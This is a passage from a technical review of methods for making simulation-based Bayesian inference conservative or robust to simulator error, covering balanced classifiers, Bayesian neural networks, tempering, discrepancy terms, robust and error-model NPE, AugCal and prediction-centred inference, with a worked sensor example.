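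In the experiments, ensembles had consistently higher coverage than their average member, and larger ensembles had higher coverage than smaller ones. Some ensembles were still overconfident. Hermans and colleagues also tried bagging, which trains each network on a random resample of the simulations, drawn with replacement. Bagging did not always raise coverage, even though it should also make the networks disagree. This may be because each resample contains only about 63% of the distinct simulations, so each network learns from less data.

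However inaccurate the simulator, an ensemble that averages its members' densities has a log score on real data at least as good as the members' average score. This is because the logarithm is concave, so $\log\bar q(\theta\mid x)$ is at least the average of $\log q_j(\theta\mid x)$ for every $\theta$ and $x$. Coverage has no such guarantee, which is why Cannon and colleagues could find ensembles that were no more conservative than a typical member.

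### Balancing a classifier

Delaunoy, Hermans and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Reliable Simulation-Based Inference with Balanced Neural Ratio Estimation*, changed the training loss instead. Their method builds on NRE, which trains a classifier on two kinds of pairs. Joint pairs consist of a parameter value and the observation that the simulator produced from it. Shuffled pairs combine a parameter value with an observation produced from some other value. The classifier outputs a number $\hat d(\theta,x)$ between 0 and 1, the probability that the pair is a joint one. With equal numbers of both kinds, the best possible classifier is

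$$d(\theta,x)=\frac{p(\theta,x)}{p(\theta,x)+p(\theta)\,p(x)}.$$

The ratio $d/(1-d)$ equals $p(\theta\mid x)/p(\theta)$, so multiplying it by the prior gives the posterior. For example, an output of $d = 0.9$ means that this value of $\theta$ is nine times as probable after the observation as before it.

A classifier is balanced if its mean outputs on the two kinds of pairs sum to 1:

$$\mathbb{E}_{p(\theta,x)}\big[\hat d(\theta,x)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{p(\theta)p(x)}\big[\hat d(\theta,x)\big]=1.$$

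Half of the training pairs are drawn from the joint distribution, so the condition only requires the classifier's average output over all pairs to be one half. The best classifier meets this condition because multiplying $d$ by $p(\theta,x)+p(\theta)p(x)$ gives $p(\theta,x)$, which integrates to 1, so its average output is one half. A classifier that always outputs 0.5 also meets the condition, and its posterior equals the prior.

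Two inequalities follow. For a balanced classifier, the function $\big(p(\theta,x)+p(\theta)p(x)\big)\hat d(\theta,x)$ integrates to 1, so it is a probability density. Its Kullback–Leibler divergence from $p(\theta,x)$ cannot be negative, which means that the average of $\log(d/\hat d)$ over joint pairs is at least 0. Jensen's inequality then gives the first result below, and the same steps for shuffled pairs give the second:

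$$\mathbb{E}_{p(\theta,x)}\left[\frac{d(\theta,x)}{\hat d(\theta,x)}\right]\ge1,\qquad \mathbb{E}_{p(\theta)p(x)}\left[\frac{1-d(\theta,x)}{1-\hat d(\theta,x)}\right]\ge1.$$

Delaunoy and colleagues interpret these inequalities as a tendency towards caution. On average, a balanced classifier gives the correct class less probability than the best classifier would, which should place the resulting posterior somewhere between the prior and the exact posterior. They warn that the inequalities hold only in expectation and guarantee nothing about a single inference.

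A small example shows how much this warning matters. Let $\theta$ take five equally likely values, and let the simulator output the right value 80% of the time and otherwise one of the four wrong ones at random. The best classifier outputs 0.8 when the pair matches and 0.2 when it does not. A classifier that outputs 0.95 and 0.05 instead has a mean output of 0.77 on joint pairs and 0.23 on shuffled pairs, so it is balanced. Its normalised posterior still gives 99% probability to a value that is right only 80% of the time. The first inequality holds, with an average ratio of about 1.47, because the classifier's output is far too low on the 20% of joint pairs that do not match. Delaunoy later acknowledged in his thesis that the theory offers only an intuition for why balancing works and establishes no direct link with coverage.

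In practice, training adds a squared penalty to the classifier's usual loss $L$:

$$L+\gamma\left(\mathbb{E}_{p(\theta,x)}\big[\hat d(\theta,x)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{p(\theta)p(x)}\big[\hat d(\theta,x)\big]-1\right)^2.$$

The evidence for the method is mainly experimental. With a penalty weight of $\gamma=100$, balanced NRE was conservative on every benchmark and at every budget from 1,024 to 131,072 simulations, averaged over five training runs. Ordinary NRE was often overconfident, especially at small budgets. However, balanced NRE gave the true values a lower average log density than ordinary NRE did, which means its posteriors were less informative. On a particle-physics problem that Delaunoy and colleagues examined in detail, the balanced posteriors were wider and their centres were slightly further from the true values. Both differences shrank as the budget grew.

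The weight $\gamma$ controls how conservative the estimator is. On the same problem, with 1,024 simulations, coverage changed from too low to too high at a weight of about 25. From about 1,000 upwards, the posterior collapsed to the prior. This happens because training estimates the two means from small batches, and a large weight amplifies the random error in these estimates until always answering 0.5 becomes the easiest solution. Without this error, a large weight should in theory do no harm, since the penalty is zero for the best classifier. Delaunoy and colleagues recommend starting with a small weight and raising it until the estimator is conservative, which requires a coverage test on simulations.

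Delaunoy, Miller and colleagues (2023), in *Balancing Simulation-based Inference for Conservative Posteriors*, extended the idea to NPE. A posterior estimator $q_\phi$ contains an implicit classifier,

$$\hat d(\theta,x)=\frac{q_\phi(\theta\mid x)/p(\theta)}{1+q_\phi(\theta\mid x)/p(\theta)},$$

and the same penalty applies to it. Because $q_\phi$ must sum to 1 over $\theta$, it cannot reproduce the overconfident classifier from the example. An estimator that gives 95% probability to the indicated value and divides the rest equally has mean outputs that sum to 0.88, so it incurs a penalty. One that gives the indicated value only 50% incurs a penalty too, with a sum of 1.10. Only the exact posterior and the prior satisfy the condition in this example, so the condition itself does not favour caution over confidence. Any lean towards caution must come from how training proceeds when data are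 scarce.

The balanced versions of NPE and of a second ratio method were conservative on most benchmarks. The exception was Two Moons, an artificial problem with two crescent-shaped groups of plausible values, where every algorithm was overconfident with or without balancing. On two other problems, NPE networks struggled to satisfy the balance condition when trained on few simulations. Delaunoy and colleagues (2023) suggest this may be because an NPE network has to learn the prior from examples, whereas NRE multiplies its estimated ratio by the known prior. Starting the network close to the prior reduced the imbalance. The penalty requires the posterior density, so it cannot be applied to methods that only produce samples.

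### Penalising poor coverage during training

Balancing affects coverage only indirectly. Falkiewicz, Delaunoy and colleagues put coverage directly into the training loss. Delaunoy describes the method as penalizing either miscalibration or overconfidence.

Such a penalty can be computed from simulated pairs $(\theta,x)$. For each pair, let $u$ be the probability that the network's posterior assigns to parameter values with a higher density than the true $\theta$. The highest-density region at level $1-\alpha$ contains the true $\theta$ when $u$ is at most $1-\alpha$, so the distribution of $u$ over many pairs determines the coverage at every level. If the network is calibrated, $u$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1. If it is overconfident, $u$ is near 1 too often, because the true $\theta$ falls too often in the tails of the posterior. A penalty on miscalibration counts any departure from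 an even spread, while a penalty on overconfidence counts only an excess of high values.

Training follows the slope of the loss, but coverage is a count of hits and misses, and a small change in the weights usually leaves that count unchanged. Its slope is therefore zero almost everywhere, so the method needs a smooth substitute. It also needs the ordinary training loss, because the prior has exact coverage and so would satisfy either penalty.

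### Bayesian neural networks

Both penalties depend on averages that training has to estimate from simulations, and Delaunoy reports that balancing becomes problematic when there are very few. Delaunoy, de la Brassinne Bonardeaux and colleagues (2024), in *Low-Budget Simulation-Based Inference with Bayesian Neural Networks*, proposed a method for this situation. With few training examples, many different settings of the network's weights fit equally well and disagree on new observations. Instead of choosing one setting, a Bayesian neural network keeps a probability distribution over the weights and averages the predictions:

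$$\hat p(\theta\mid x)=\int q_\phi(\theta\mid x)\,p(\phi\mid D)\,d\phi,$$

where $D$ is the set of training simulations. An ensemble is a crude version of the same average.

Bayes' theorem requires a prior over the weights, and with ten simulations the result depends heavily on that prior. The usual prior is an independent normal distribution for each weight. On one benchmark, none of the normal priors that Delaunoy and colleagues tried gave calibrated predictions before training, and they saw no reason to expect a few simulations to fix this.

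They therefore started from the predictions and worked back to the weights. The prior over $\theta$ is calibrated, so an untrained network should on average return it. They expressed this as a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions with a chosen average function and a rule for how individual functions deviate from it. Here, each function assigns a posterior density to each pair $(\theta,x)$, and the average function is $p(\theta)$, so the average prediction before training is calibrated whatever the rule for deviations. The functions must still deviate from $p(\theta)$, because otherwise no amount of data could move the network away from the prior. Before training, they optimised a mean and a standard deviation for each weight so that randomly drawn networks behave like these functions. This step needs no simulations if the possible ranges of $\theta$ and $x$ are known.

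The 2024 study reports conservative posteriors from budgets of around ten simulations. Delaunoy's thesis qualifies this, reporting that coverage averaged over all levels was above the nominal value or only slightly below it, with no guarantee that it would always be conservative. The Bayesian networks still clearly improved on the other methods tested, including balanced NPE and ensembles. However, Delaunoy estimates that they may need a few orders of magnitude more simulations than ordinary NPE to reach the same log density. Their predictions were also slower because each one averaged the outputs of 100 sampled networks.

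Training balances the fit to the simulations against closeness to the prior over weights. Setting a parameter called the temperature to 0.01 makes closeness a hundred times less important. The networks then learn faster but are sometimes overconfident, though less so than ordinary NPE.

Delaunoy and colleagues used this temperature in a cosmology test, inferring the density of matter in the universe and the strength of its clumping from 24 summary numbers that describe how galaxies cluster. The full collection of 44,100 simulations took over 35 million processor hours to generate, or about 800 hours each. The team used 2,000 of them, 1,800 for training and 200 for testing. Single networks could be overconfident when trained on small subsets, whereas the Bayesian network was conservative and had a higher log density. A few hundred simulations were enough for calibrated and informative posteriors.

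With 200 test cases, the measured coverage of a 95% region has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, and that of a 50% region about 3.5. The test can therefore rule out severe overconfidence but not a modest amount. All 200 test universes were simulations, so the test provides no evidence about real galaxies.

### Tempering the likelihood

Another way to widen a posterior is to give the data less influence on it. A tempered posterior, also called a power posterior, raises the likelihood to a power $\beta$ between 0 and 1:

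$$p_\beta(\theta\mid x)\propto p(x\mid\theta)^\beta\,p(\theta).$$

Tempering raises the likelihood to a power $\beta$ between 0 and 1 before multiplying it by the prior. Setting $\beta=1$ gives the ordinary posterior, and $\beta=0$ gives the prior. For $n$ independent readings, a power of $\beta$ has the same effect on the posterior's width as reducing their number to $\beta n$. If the readings are normal and the prior is broad, tempering multiplies the width by $k=1/\sqrt\beta$, so a power of 0.25 doubles it. The network doesn't have to be retrained, since its estimate of $p(\theta\mid x)/p(\theta)$ can be raised to the power $\beta$ and multiplied by the prior.

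The "temperature" of a Bayesian neural network weakens the prior over the network's weights. This usually narrows the posterior over $\theta$, whereas tempering the likelihood widens it.

Unlike the other methods, tempering is mainly a response to misspecification. In a review of related work, Delaunoy and colleagues (2022) note that it can make inference more robust to a wrong model, and that practitioners choose the power by judgement or derive it from the observed data. They also cite Miller and Dunson, who justify tempering by conditioning on the simulated data being close to the observed data rather than equal to them. If relative entropy (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures closeness, a tempered posterior approximates the resulting posterior.

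The sensor with the imaginary offset shows the effect of the power. With 24 readings, an offset of 1 and the same prior centred on the truth, the formulas give:

| Power $\beta$ | Average offset of the posterior mean | Posterior standard deviation | Coverage of the 95% interval | Coverage if the simulator were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96 | 0.20 | 0.2% | 95% |
| 0.5 | 0.92 | 0.28 | 2% | 99.6% |
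| 0.25 | 0.86 | 0.38 | 25% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1 | 0.71 | 0.54 | 99% | over 99.9% |

Halving the power barely changes coverage, but lowering it from 0.25 to 0.1 raises coverage from 25% to 99%. Part of the improvement comes from the prior, which is centred on the true value and pulls the posterior back towards it. To choose a suitable power, a user would have to know roughly how large the offset is, which they cannot learn from the readings.

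### Disagreement between networks and flatter outputs

Two posteriors can be equally wide for different reasons. Delaunoy and colleagues separate the reasons by splitting the entropy $H$ of the averaged posterior, a measure of how spread out it is:

$$H\big[\hat p(\theta\mid x)\big]=\mathbb{E}_{\phi}\Big[H\big[q_\phi(\theta\mid x)\big]\Big]+I(\theta,\phi).$$

The first term, called aleatoric uncertainty (randomness in the quantity itself), is the average spread of the individual networks' posteriors. The second, called epistemic uncertainty (doubt about which network is right), is the mutual information between $\theta$ and the weights. It measures how much the networks disagree and is zero when they all return the same posterior.

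Delaunoy and colleagues compared the methods on a benchmark, where ensembles and Bayesian networks had a substantial second term. Balanced NPE is a single network, so it had no second term, and it became better calibrated by artificially increasing the first term. Coverage regularisation also trains a single network, and tempering rescales whatever posterior it starts from, so both belong in the same group as balanced NPE.

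The difference matters most for unfamiliar observations. Networks tend to disagree when they extrapolate, so an ensemble or a Bayesian network can return a wider posterior for an unfamiliar observation than for a familiar one. Balancing and coverage regularisation have no such mechanism, because their penalties only constrain the network's behaviour on simulations. Tempering with a fixed power widens the posterior by the same rule for every observation.

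But the split can be misleading at very small simulation budgets. With almost no training data, the sampled Bayesian networks all return something close to the prior over $\theta$. Because their outputs are so similar, the epistemic term is small even though there is not yet enough data to tell which network is right. The term grows as the networks begin to learn and move away from the prior, then shrinks again with more simulations.

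### Every average is over simulated pairs

The balance condition averages the classifier's outputs over joint and shuffled pairs, and the simulator produces the observations in both. Coverage regularisation, the coverage test that Hermans and colleagues used, and simulation-based calibration (the standard rank test) in its original form all average over joint pairs. Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues (2026) describe this rank test as a check of self-consistency in *Posterior SBC*.

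These methods therefore address approximation error, as their inventors say. Hermans and colleagues assume a correct simulator and call the gap between simulation and reality "orthogonal to our work". The 2022 paper on balancing makes the same assumption and adds that real applications often violate it. Cannon and colleagues point out that the studies establishing the accuracy of neural SBI covered only well-specified problems.

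In the sensor example, the simulator's exact posterior satisfies the balance condition and incurs no coverage penalty, but after 24 real readings its 95% interval almost never contains the true value. A balanced estimator trained on few simulations would probably return a wider interval, which might contain the true value more often. But the extra width would depend on the number of training simulations and the weight of the penalty, not on the size of the sensor's offset. As the number of simulations grows, balanced estimators and Bayesian networks both approach the simulator's exact posterior, so the extra width disappears even if the simulator is wrong.

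## Methods that allow for errors in the simulator

Extra width remains when simulations are plentiful only if it comes from an assumption about how the simulator differs from reality. The methods below account for this difference in the simulator's output, in individual summaries of the data, in the training simulations, or in the spread of parameter values. Either the user states how large the difference may be or the method estimates it from real observations.

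### The discrepancy term

This approach dates back at least to 2001, when Kennedy and O'Hagan wrote a real measurement as the sum of three parts:

$$y(\xi)=f(\theta,\xi)+\delta(\xi)+\varepsilon.$$

Here $\xi$ stands for the conditions of the experiment, such as the fan power in the wind tunnel, $f$ is the simulator's output, and $\varepsilon$ is measurement noise. The discrepancy $\delta(\xi)$ is the difference between reality and the simulator's output under those conditions, even when $\theta$ is correct. The user gives $\delta$ a prior, usually a Gaussian process, and infers $\delta$ and $\theta$ together, so that uncertainty about the simulator widens the posterior for $\theta$. *Physical Parameter Calibration* (2022) lists applications from spot welding to climate prediction.

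The sensor with the imaginary offset shows what the prior on $\delta$ does. The simulator adds an offset of 1 that the real sensor lacks, so the true discrepancy is $-1$. With 24 readings, a normal prior on a constant $\delta$, and the same prior on $\theta$ as before (centred on the truth, with a standard deviation of 1), the formulas give:

| Prior on $\delta$ | Average offset of the posterior mean | Posterior standard deviation | Coverage of the 95% interval |
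|---|---|---|---|
| No discrepancy term | 0.96 | 0.20 | 0.2% |
| Mean 0, standard deviation 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.22 | 0.4% |
| Mean 0, standard deviation 0.5 | 0.77 | 0.48 | 84% |
| Mean 0, standard deviation 1 | 0.49 | 0.71 | over 99.9% |
| Mean 0, standard deviation 5 | 0.04 | 0.98 | over 99.9% |
| Mean $-1$, standard deviation 0.1 | 0.00 | 0.22 | 97% |

A vague prior on $\delta$ restores coverage by making the posterior for $\theta$ depend very little on the data. When the prior on $\delta$ has a standard deviation of 5, the posterior for $\theta$ is almost the same as the prior on $\theta$, and its offset is small only because that prior is centred on the truth. Even when the prior on $\delta$ has a standard deviation of 1, the posterior's standard deviation stays above 0.7 however many readings the user takes. Only the last row gives a short interval that contains the true value, and it requires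 knowing the sensor's error in advance. An equally confident prior centred on $+1$ would give an interval that practically never contains the true value.

The readings alone cannot determine $\theta$ because they depend only on the sum of $f$ and $\delta$, and for any $\theta$, some $\delta$ makes up the difference between simulator and reality exactly. *Physical Parameter Calibration* therefore calls Kennedy and O'Hagan's model unidentifiable. This matters little when $\theta$ is only a tuning parameter, a setting that users adjust to make the output fit, but it does matter when $\theta$ is a physical quantity. Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan showed in 2014 that a vague prior on $\delta$ does not recover the true $\theta$, but an informative one can. In their example, they made the prior informative by constraining the Gaussian process.

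Two studies of blood flow show a similar pattern in a more realistic model. Both fit a simplified model of the arteries, with a resistance and a compliance (how easily the vessels stretch), to artificial data from a fuller model. In *Bayesian Calibration of Imperfect Computer Models using Physics-Informed Priors* (2022), the error in the estimated resistance grew with the difference between the two models. The fit also overestimated the measurement noise, so it had treated part of the simulator's error as noise, but this did not remove the bias. Once the model included a discrepancy term, the posteriors covered the true values. *Learning Physics between Digital Twins with Low-Fidelity Models and Physics-Informed Gaussian Processes* (2022) fitted data from several individuals, and its posteriors also covered every true value, though some were very wide. Sharing information between individuals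 then reduced the uncertainty by about a third for the resistance and almost half for the compliance.

It is hard to tell from the data when a discrepancy term is needed. *Uncertainty quantification in mechanics* (2026) recommends one when the differences between the data and the fitted model vary smoothly with the experimental conditions. But Mathews and Vial (2017), who work on groundwater, warn in *Overcoming Model Simplifications When Quantifying Predictive Uncertainty* that a simplified model may show no visible misfit, as happens with the sensor. They propose describing in detail how the modeller believes the system works, then deriving a prior for the simplified model from that description. For linear models with normal distributions, they work out when this gives predictions that are accurate or at least conservative. The derived prior can only account for simplifications that the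 modeller knows about.

A discrepancy term can represent any error that adds to the simulator's output and resembles functions that are plausible under the term's prior. It is less useful for predicting the effects of interventions or of conditions far from the data, because a correction fitted under one set of conditions may not hold under another.

### Robust NPE and errors in individual summaries

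A neural network adds a further problem, because it may extrapolate when a real observation looks unlike any simulation. Ward and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Neural Posterior Estimation and Statistical Model Criticism*, deal with this by correcting the observation before the network receives it. They assume that the simulator reproduces some summaries of the data well and may get others badly wrong. After rescaling every summary to have mean 0 and variance 1 across simulations, they relate each observed summary $y_j$ to the value $x_j$ that a correct simulator would have produced:

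$$p(y_j\mid x_j)=(1-\rho)\,\mathcal N(y_j;x_j,\sigma^2)+\rho\,\mathrm{Cauchy}(y_j;x_j,\tau).$$

The first part, called the spike, is a very narrow distribution for summaries the simulator gets right. The second part, called the slab, is a wide distribution with heavy tails for summaries it gets wrong. The parameter $\rho$ is the prior probability of an error.

The method trains an ordinary NPE network, along with a second model that learns the distribution $p(x)$ of simulated summaries. For a real observation, it then draws plausible clean summaries $\tilde x$, called denoised summaries, from

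$$p(\tilde x\mid y)\propto p(\tilde x)\prod_j p(y_j\mid\tilde x_j).$$

It passes each $\tilde x$ to the NPE network and averages the resulting posteriors. The calculation also gives the probability that each summary belongs to the slab, so the user can see where the simulator may be failing.

In the toy problem of Cannon and colleagues, the readings had a standard deviation of 2.24, whereas that of simulated readings stayed close to 1. The spike cannot account for such a large gap, so the slab does, and the denoised standard deviation returns to around 1. The network then receives an input similar to its training data and does not have to extrapolate. But the extra noise also makes the mean of the readings less accurate. Because that mean still looks ordinary, any allowance for its error has to come from the user's choice of $\rho$ and $\tau$.

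The sensor example shows how much the result depends on that choice. Its single summary, the mean of 24 readings, lies on average only one standard deviation from the centre of the simulated values. Suppose the user sets $\rho$ to 50% and $\tau$ to a quarter of the summary's simulated standard deviation. After the readings, the probability of an error is about 48%, so the data provide almost no information about whether there is one. When the mean reading takes its average value, the central 95% interval from the averaged posterior just reaches the true $\theta$, but it would not if the user had set $\rho$ to 5%.

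This kind of caution loses a lot of precision when the simulator is right. With $\rho=50\%$ and the same slab in the toy problem, an observation near the centre of the prior would get a 95% interval for $\theta$ of about $\pm3.2$ instead of $\pm0.2$, even if every reading had come from the simulator. *Robustifying Approximate Bayesian Computation* (2025), which uses a spike-and-slab prior on adjustments to the summaries in ABC, reports 100% coverage for both parameters in one example. This is safe, but it means the regions were wider than they needed to be.

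Robust NPE works best when a few summaries are clearly incompatible with the simulator. It assumes that the error is not spread over all the summaries, and it cannot detect an error that leaves them looking ordinary. It also runs an MCMC sampler for each new observation, which makes it slow for large datasets.

### Learning the error from unlabelled observations

With many real observations, a method can estimate the typical size of the error instead of asking the user for it. O'Callaghan, Mandel and Gilmore (2025), in *Robust Amortized Simulation-Based Inference via Learned Error Models*, do this without knowing the true $\theta$ for any of the observations. They assume that a real observation equals a simulated one plus normal noise with mean zero:

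$$p_a(y\mid x,\theta)=\mathcal N\big(y;\,x,\,\Sigma_a(\theta)\big).$$

The covariance matrix $\Sigma_a$ describes how large the errors in each summary are and how they vary together. In one version, a neural network with weights $a$ computes the matrix from $\theta$. In a simpler version, the matrix is the same for all $\theta$.

Training has three stages. The first uses simulations to learn the likelihood $p(x\mid\theta)$ and an initial NPE posterior. The next fits the error model and the posterior together on the real observations $y_1,\dots,y_N$, by approximately maximising

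$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\int\!\!\int p(\theta)\,p(x\mid\theta)\,p_a(y_i\mid x,\theta)\,dx\,d\theta.$$

This makes the noisy simulations resemble the real observations as closely as the error model allows. Finally, the method freezes the error model, adds random errors drawn from it to the simulations, and continues training the posterior on these noisier examples.

O'Callaghan and colleagues tested the method on four problems, using 100,000 simulations and 10,000 unlabelled observations, 10% of which they reserved for validation. They compared it with ordinary NPE and with noisy NPE, which trains on simulations corrupted by a fixed error model. The table gives the signed area between the coverage curve and the diagonal for 1,000 new observations. Negative values here indicate overconfidence.

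| Problem | Difference between test data and simulations | NPE | Fixed error model | Learned error model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour cells | Cells missing from tumour cores | −0.44 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Epidemic | 5% of weekend infections reported on Mondays | −0.45 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Pendulum | 20% measurement noise instead of 5% | −0.45 | −0.21 | 0.19 |
| Star spectra | Stars from a metal-poor stream, unlike the prior | −0.29 | −0.49 | 0.01 |

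The last column shows results for the version whose errors depend on $\theta$. The fixed error model worked on the first two problems but was overconfident on the pendulum and the spectra, where its assumed errors did not resemble the real ones. Learning the error raised the average log density of the true values on every problem, for example from $-6.0$ to $1.3$ on the epidemic problem.

Better coverage did not always mean better estimates. On the epidemic task, the typical error fell from 0.67 to 0.44, probably because the network learned to give less weight to the summaries that the reporting delay had distorted. On the pendulum task, it rose from 0.06 to 0.09, so the gain there came entirely from better-calibrated uncertainty. The test data were simulated, so the benchmark does not show how well a normal error model describes the faults of a real instrument.

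An error model that assumes zero-mean errors cannot shift the simulations to correct a constant offset in the sensor's readings, so it adds noise instead. Suppose a laboratory takes 24 readings of each of many objects whose true values follow the prior, which has a standard deviation of 1, and the readings average 1 below the simulated ones. The error model fits this gap by adding noise with a standard deviation of 1, equal to the offset. The 95% intervals then contain the true value about 96% of the time instead of 0.2%, but the posterior's standard deviation grows from 0.20 to 0.71. Subtracting 1 from the simulated readings would have corrected the offset without widening the posterior.

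If the simulator were correct and the objects had lower values than the prior assumed, the method would learn the same noise and widen the posteriors by the same factor of 3.6, even though the original posteriors already had about 95% coverage.

Some errors do not show up in the learned noise. If a sensor reported only half of each true value, and true values were centred on zero, the real readings would be less spread out than the simulated ones. Adding noise could only spread the simulations out more, so the simpler version would fit best with no noise, and the posterior would remain biased. O'Callaghan and colleagues acknowledge that bias can remain when the error model cannot represent the actual error, and suggest adding offsets or physical knowledge to the model. They also found poor coverage with very few observations, stable results above about 100, and slightly overcautious results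 when the simulator was correct.

### Randomising and augmenting the simulations

Engineers often build the possible errors into the training data. If they are unsure of some setting $\psi$ of the simulator, such as the friction of a surface or the lighting of a scene, they draw a new value for every simulation. The network then learns from simulations that follow

$$p(x\mid\theta)=\int p(x\mid\theta,\psi)\,p(\psi)\,d\psi.$$

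Training on simulations with randomised $\psi$ gives a posterior that includes the uncertainty about $\psi$, without any change to the training loss. For the sensor, drawing the offset from a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5 gives a perfectly trained network the same posterior as the third row of the discrepancy table, with 84% coverage. A uniform draw between 0.8 and 1.2 would barely help, because that range excludes the true offset of zero. Randomisation therefore covers only the errors that its settings can produce, and it works best when the ranges include the true values without being much wider than necessary.

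Altering a simulated image is easier than altering the simulator that produced it. *AUGCAL* (Chattopadhyay, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) combines image alterations, called augmentations, with a penalty on miscalibration. It applies both to models that already use unsupervised domain adaptation, which means training on labelled simulated images together with unlabelled real ones. Such models are often confidently wrong on real images, and in the paper's comparison the more accurate ones were more confident in their mistakes.

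AugCal makes two changes to the training. It replaces each simulated image with an altered version, usually by splitting the image into spatial frequencies and randomly changing their strengths. It then adds a penalty equal to the gap between accuracy and mean confidence on the altered images:

$$L_{\text{cal}}=\left|\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf 1[\hat c_i=c_i]-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\hat p_i\right|.$$

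Here $c_i$ is the correct class, $\hat c_i$ the predicted class and $\hat p_i$ the stated confidence. The penalty alone would only calibrate the model on simulations, so the method relies on the alterations to bring simulated images closer to real ones. Chattopadhyay and colleagues checked this by measuring the maximum mean discrepancy between the features of simulated and real images. For street scenes, the alterations reduced the discrepancy by about 10%.

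The tests used real photographs with known labels, so they are more direct evidence about real data than the tests of learned error models. In one task, models trained on about 25,000 images from the game *Grand Theft Auto V* labelled every pixel in photographs of real streets. In the other, models trained on about 152,000 simulated images sorted photographs of objects into 12 classes. The table shows percentages before and after adding AugCal. For street scenes, accuracy is the average overlap between predicted and true regions.

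| Task, adaptation method and network | Accuracy | ECE | Mean confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Streets, entropy minimisation, transformer | 65.7 → 70.3 | 5.3 → 3.4 | 82.8 → 82.8 |
| Streets, entropy minimisation, convolutional | 47.8 → 50.0 | 4.9 → 3.2 | 75.8 → 74.3 |
| Streets, self-training, convolutional | 64.1 → 64.0 | 3.5 → 2.6 | 86.5 → 84.1 |
| Objects, adversarial training, transformer | 92.5 → 92.9 | 7.7 → 6.8 | 89.1 → 85.7 |
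| Objects, adversarial training, convolutional | 81.0 → 84.3 | 14.3 → 11.9 | 82.8 → 81.1 |

ECE fell in every row, by between a tenth and a third, and accuracy stayed about the same or rose. For the most accurate street-scene model, a transformer with self-training, ECE fell only from 2.9 to 2.5. Confidence in wrong predictions hardly changed, and it was high enough that a user could not pick out most errors by their low confidence. This measure can be high even without overconfidence, since a model that assigns 93% confidence to every prediction and is right 93% of the time is calibrated but still has 93% confidence in its mistakes.

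Both changes contributed. In the first row of the table, the calibration error among wrong predictions was 77.7 before any change, 77.6 with altered images alone, 75.9 with the penalty alone, and 73.0 with both. Raising the penalty to 100 times the recommended weight reduced accuracy to 27.7 and increased ECE to 6.1, which is worse than without AugCal.

Chattopadhyay and colleagues also tried temperature scaling, which divides a trained classifier's raw scores by a constant to lower or raise its confidence. They chose the constant using simulated images, and the scaling made the model more overconfident on real photographs.

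The theory behind AugCal assumes that simulated and real images differ only in how often each image occurs, and that the same image always has the same label probabilities. It then bounds the calibration loss on real images by

$$\tfrac12\,d_2+\tfrac12\,\mathbb E_{\text{sim}}\big[L_{\text{cal}}^2\big],$$

where $d_2$ measures how far the distribution of real images lies from that of simulated ones. This explains why it makes sense to reduce both terms, but it does not guarantee good calibration. Since $d_2$ equals 1 even for identical distributions, the bound never falls below one half, while the loss itself cannot exceed 1. The approach suits differences in colour, texture and lighting that the alterations imitate. It has no remedy for objects that the game never shows, or for a simulator that attaches the wrong labels to its images.

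### Prediction-centred inference

Scientists often fit a deterministic model, such as a set of differential equations, to many measurements of one system. As measurements accumulate, the posterior shrinks around the best-fitting $\theta$ even if no $\theta$ fits well, so the predictions lose their uncertainty but remain wrong. A tempered posterior with a fixed power eventually shrinks in the same way. Prediction-centred inference optimises a different quantity, so that a spread of $\theta$ values remains if the data support one.

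The usual posterior is the distribution $Q$ over $\theta$ that minimises

$$\mathbb E_{Q}\big[-\log p(y\mid\theta)\big]+D_{KL}(Q\,\|\,\text{prior}).$$

The first term scores each $\theta$ separately and averages the scores, so it favours putting all the probability on the best one. A prediction-centred method averages the predictions first and then scores the average:

$$-\log\mathbb E_{Q}\big[p(y\mid\theta)\big]+D_{KL}(Q\,\|\,\text{prior}).$$

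With this score, a mix of $\theta$ values can score better than any single value. Suppose real readings have a standard deviation of 2, but the simulator draws them with a standard deviation of 1 around $\theta$. With many readings, the usual posterior concentrates around their mean, and its 95% prediction intervals contain only 67% of new readings. If the method scores each reading separately, the best $Q$ has a standard deviation of about 1.7. Adding the simulator's noise gives predictions with the correct standard deviation of 2 and 95% coverage.

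Shen, Knoblauch and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction-Centric Uncertainty Quantification via MMD*, use a related score, the maximum mean discrepancy between the data and the averaged predictions. They tested it on a predator-prey model, with artificial data from a version that included random disturbances. The usual posterior gave narrow predictions that missed the later populations, while their method gave wider ones that avoided this overconfidence. In a second test, they fitted 11 equations for signalling inside a cell to artificial data and predicted the effect of a drug that blocks one step. The usual method again understated the uncertainty, which could mislead someone judging the drug. Their method can predict the effects of such interventions because it leaves the equations intact, whereas a fitted discrepancy term changes the model. They show these results as plots and do not report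 coverage over repeated experiments.

In *Inference in the presence of model-form uncertainties*, White, Bandy and Portone (2025) applied the idea to physics models, using the log score above. They first fitted a straight line to 40 points from a curve. As they made the curve bend more, the usual posterior moved away from the true parameters but kept nearly the same width, while the prediction-centred posterior widened. Its centre also became more biased, though less so at the strongest bend.

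The larger example concerned a pollutant carried by groundwater. It used artificial concentrations at 64 positions to fit a model that left out dispersion, the extra spreading caused by uneven ground. The usual posterior concentrated on wrong values for the water's velocity and the diffusion coefficient, and its predictions missed much of the data. The prediction-centred intervals contained the data, and the parameter estimates were less biased, although some error in the diffusion coefficient remained.

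White and colleagues then added an approximate dispersion term with two unknown parameters to the equations. The new term reduced the bias in the diffusion coefficient but increased it in the velocity. The usual method still understated the uncertainty. Combining the extra term with prediction-centred inference gave narrower predictions that still covered the data. A user who knows roughly which process is missing can therefore recover some of the precision lost by widening the uncertainty.

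These benefits require many more simulator runs. In the straight-line example, estimating the prediction-centred score from 100 values of $\theta$ gave errors of up to about 600%, compared with 20% for the usual score. An accurate estimate took 10,000 values, and the fit needs a new estimate at every step. For the groundwater model, White and colleagues avoided these extra runs by scoring each position separately and ignoring how the predictions at different positions vary together. The same approximation in the straight-line example increased the total variance of the parameters from 0.44 to 1.96, so it may account for part of the extra width in the groundwater results.

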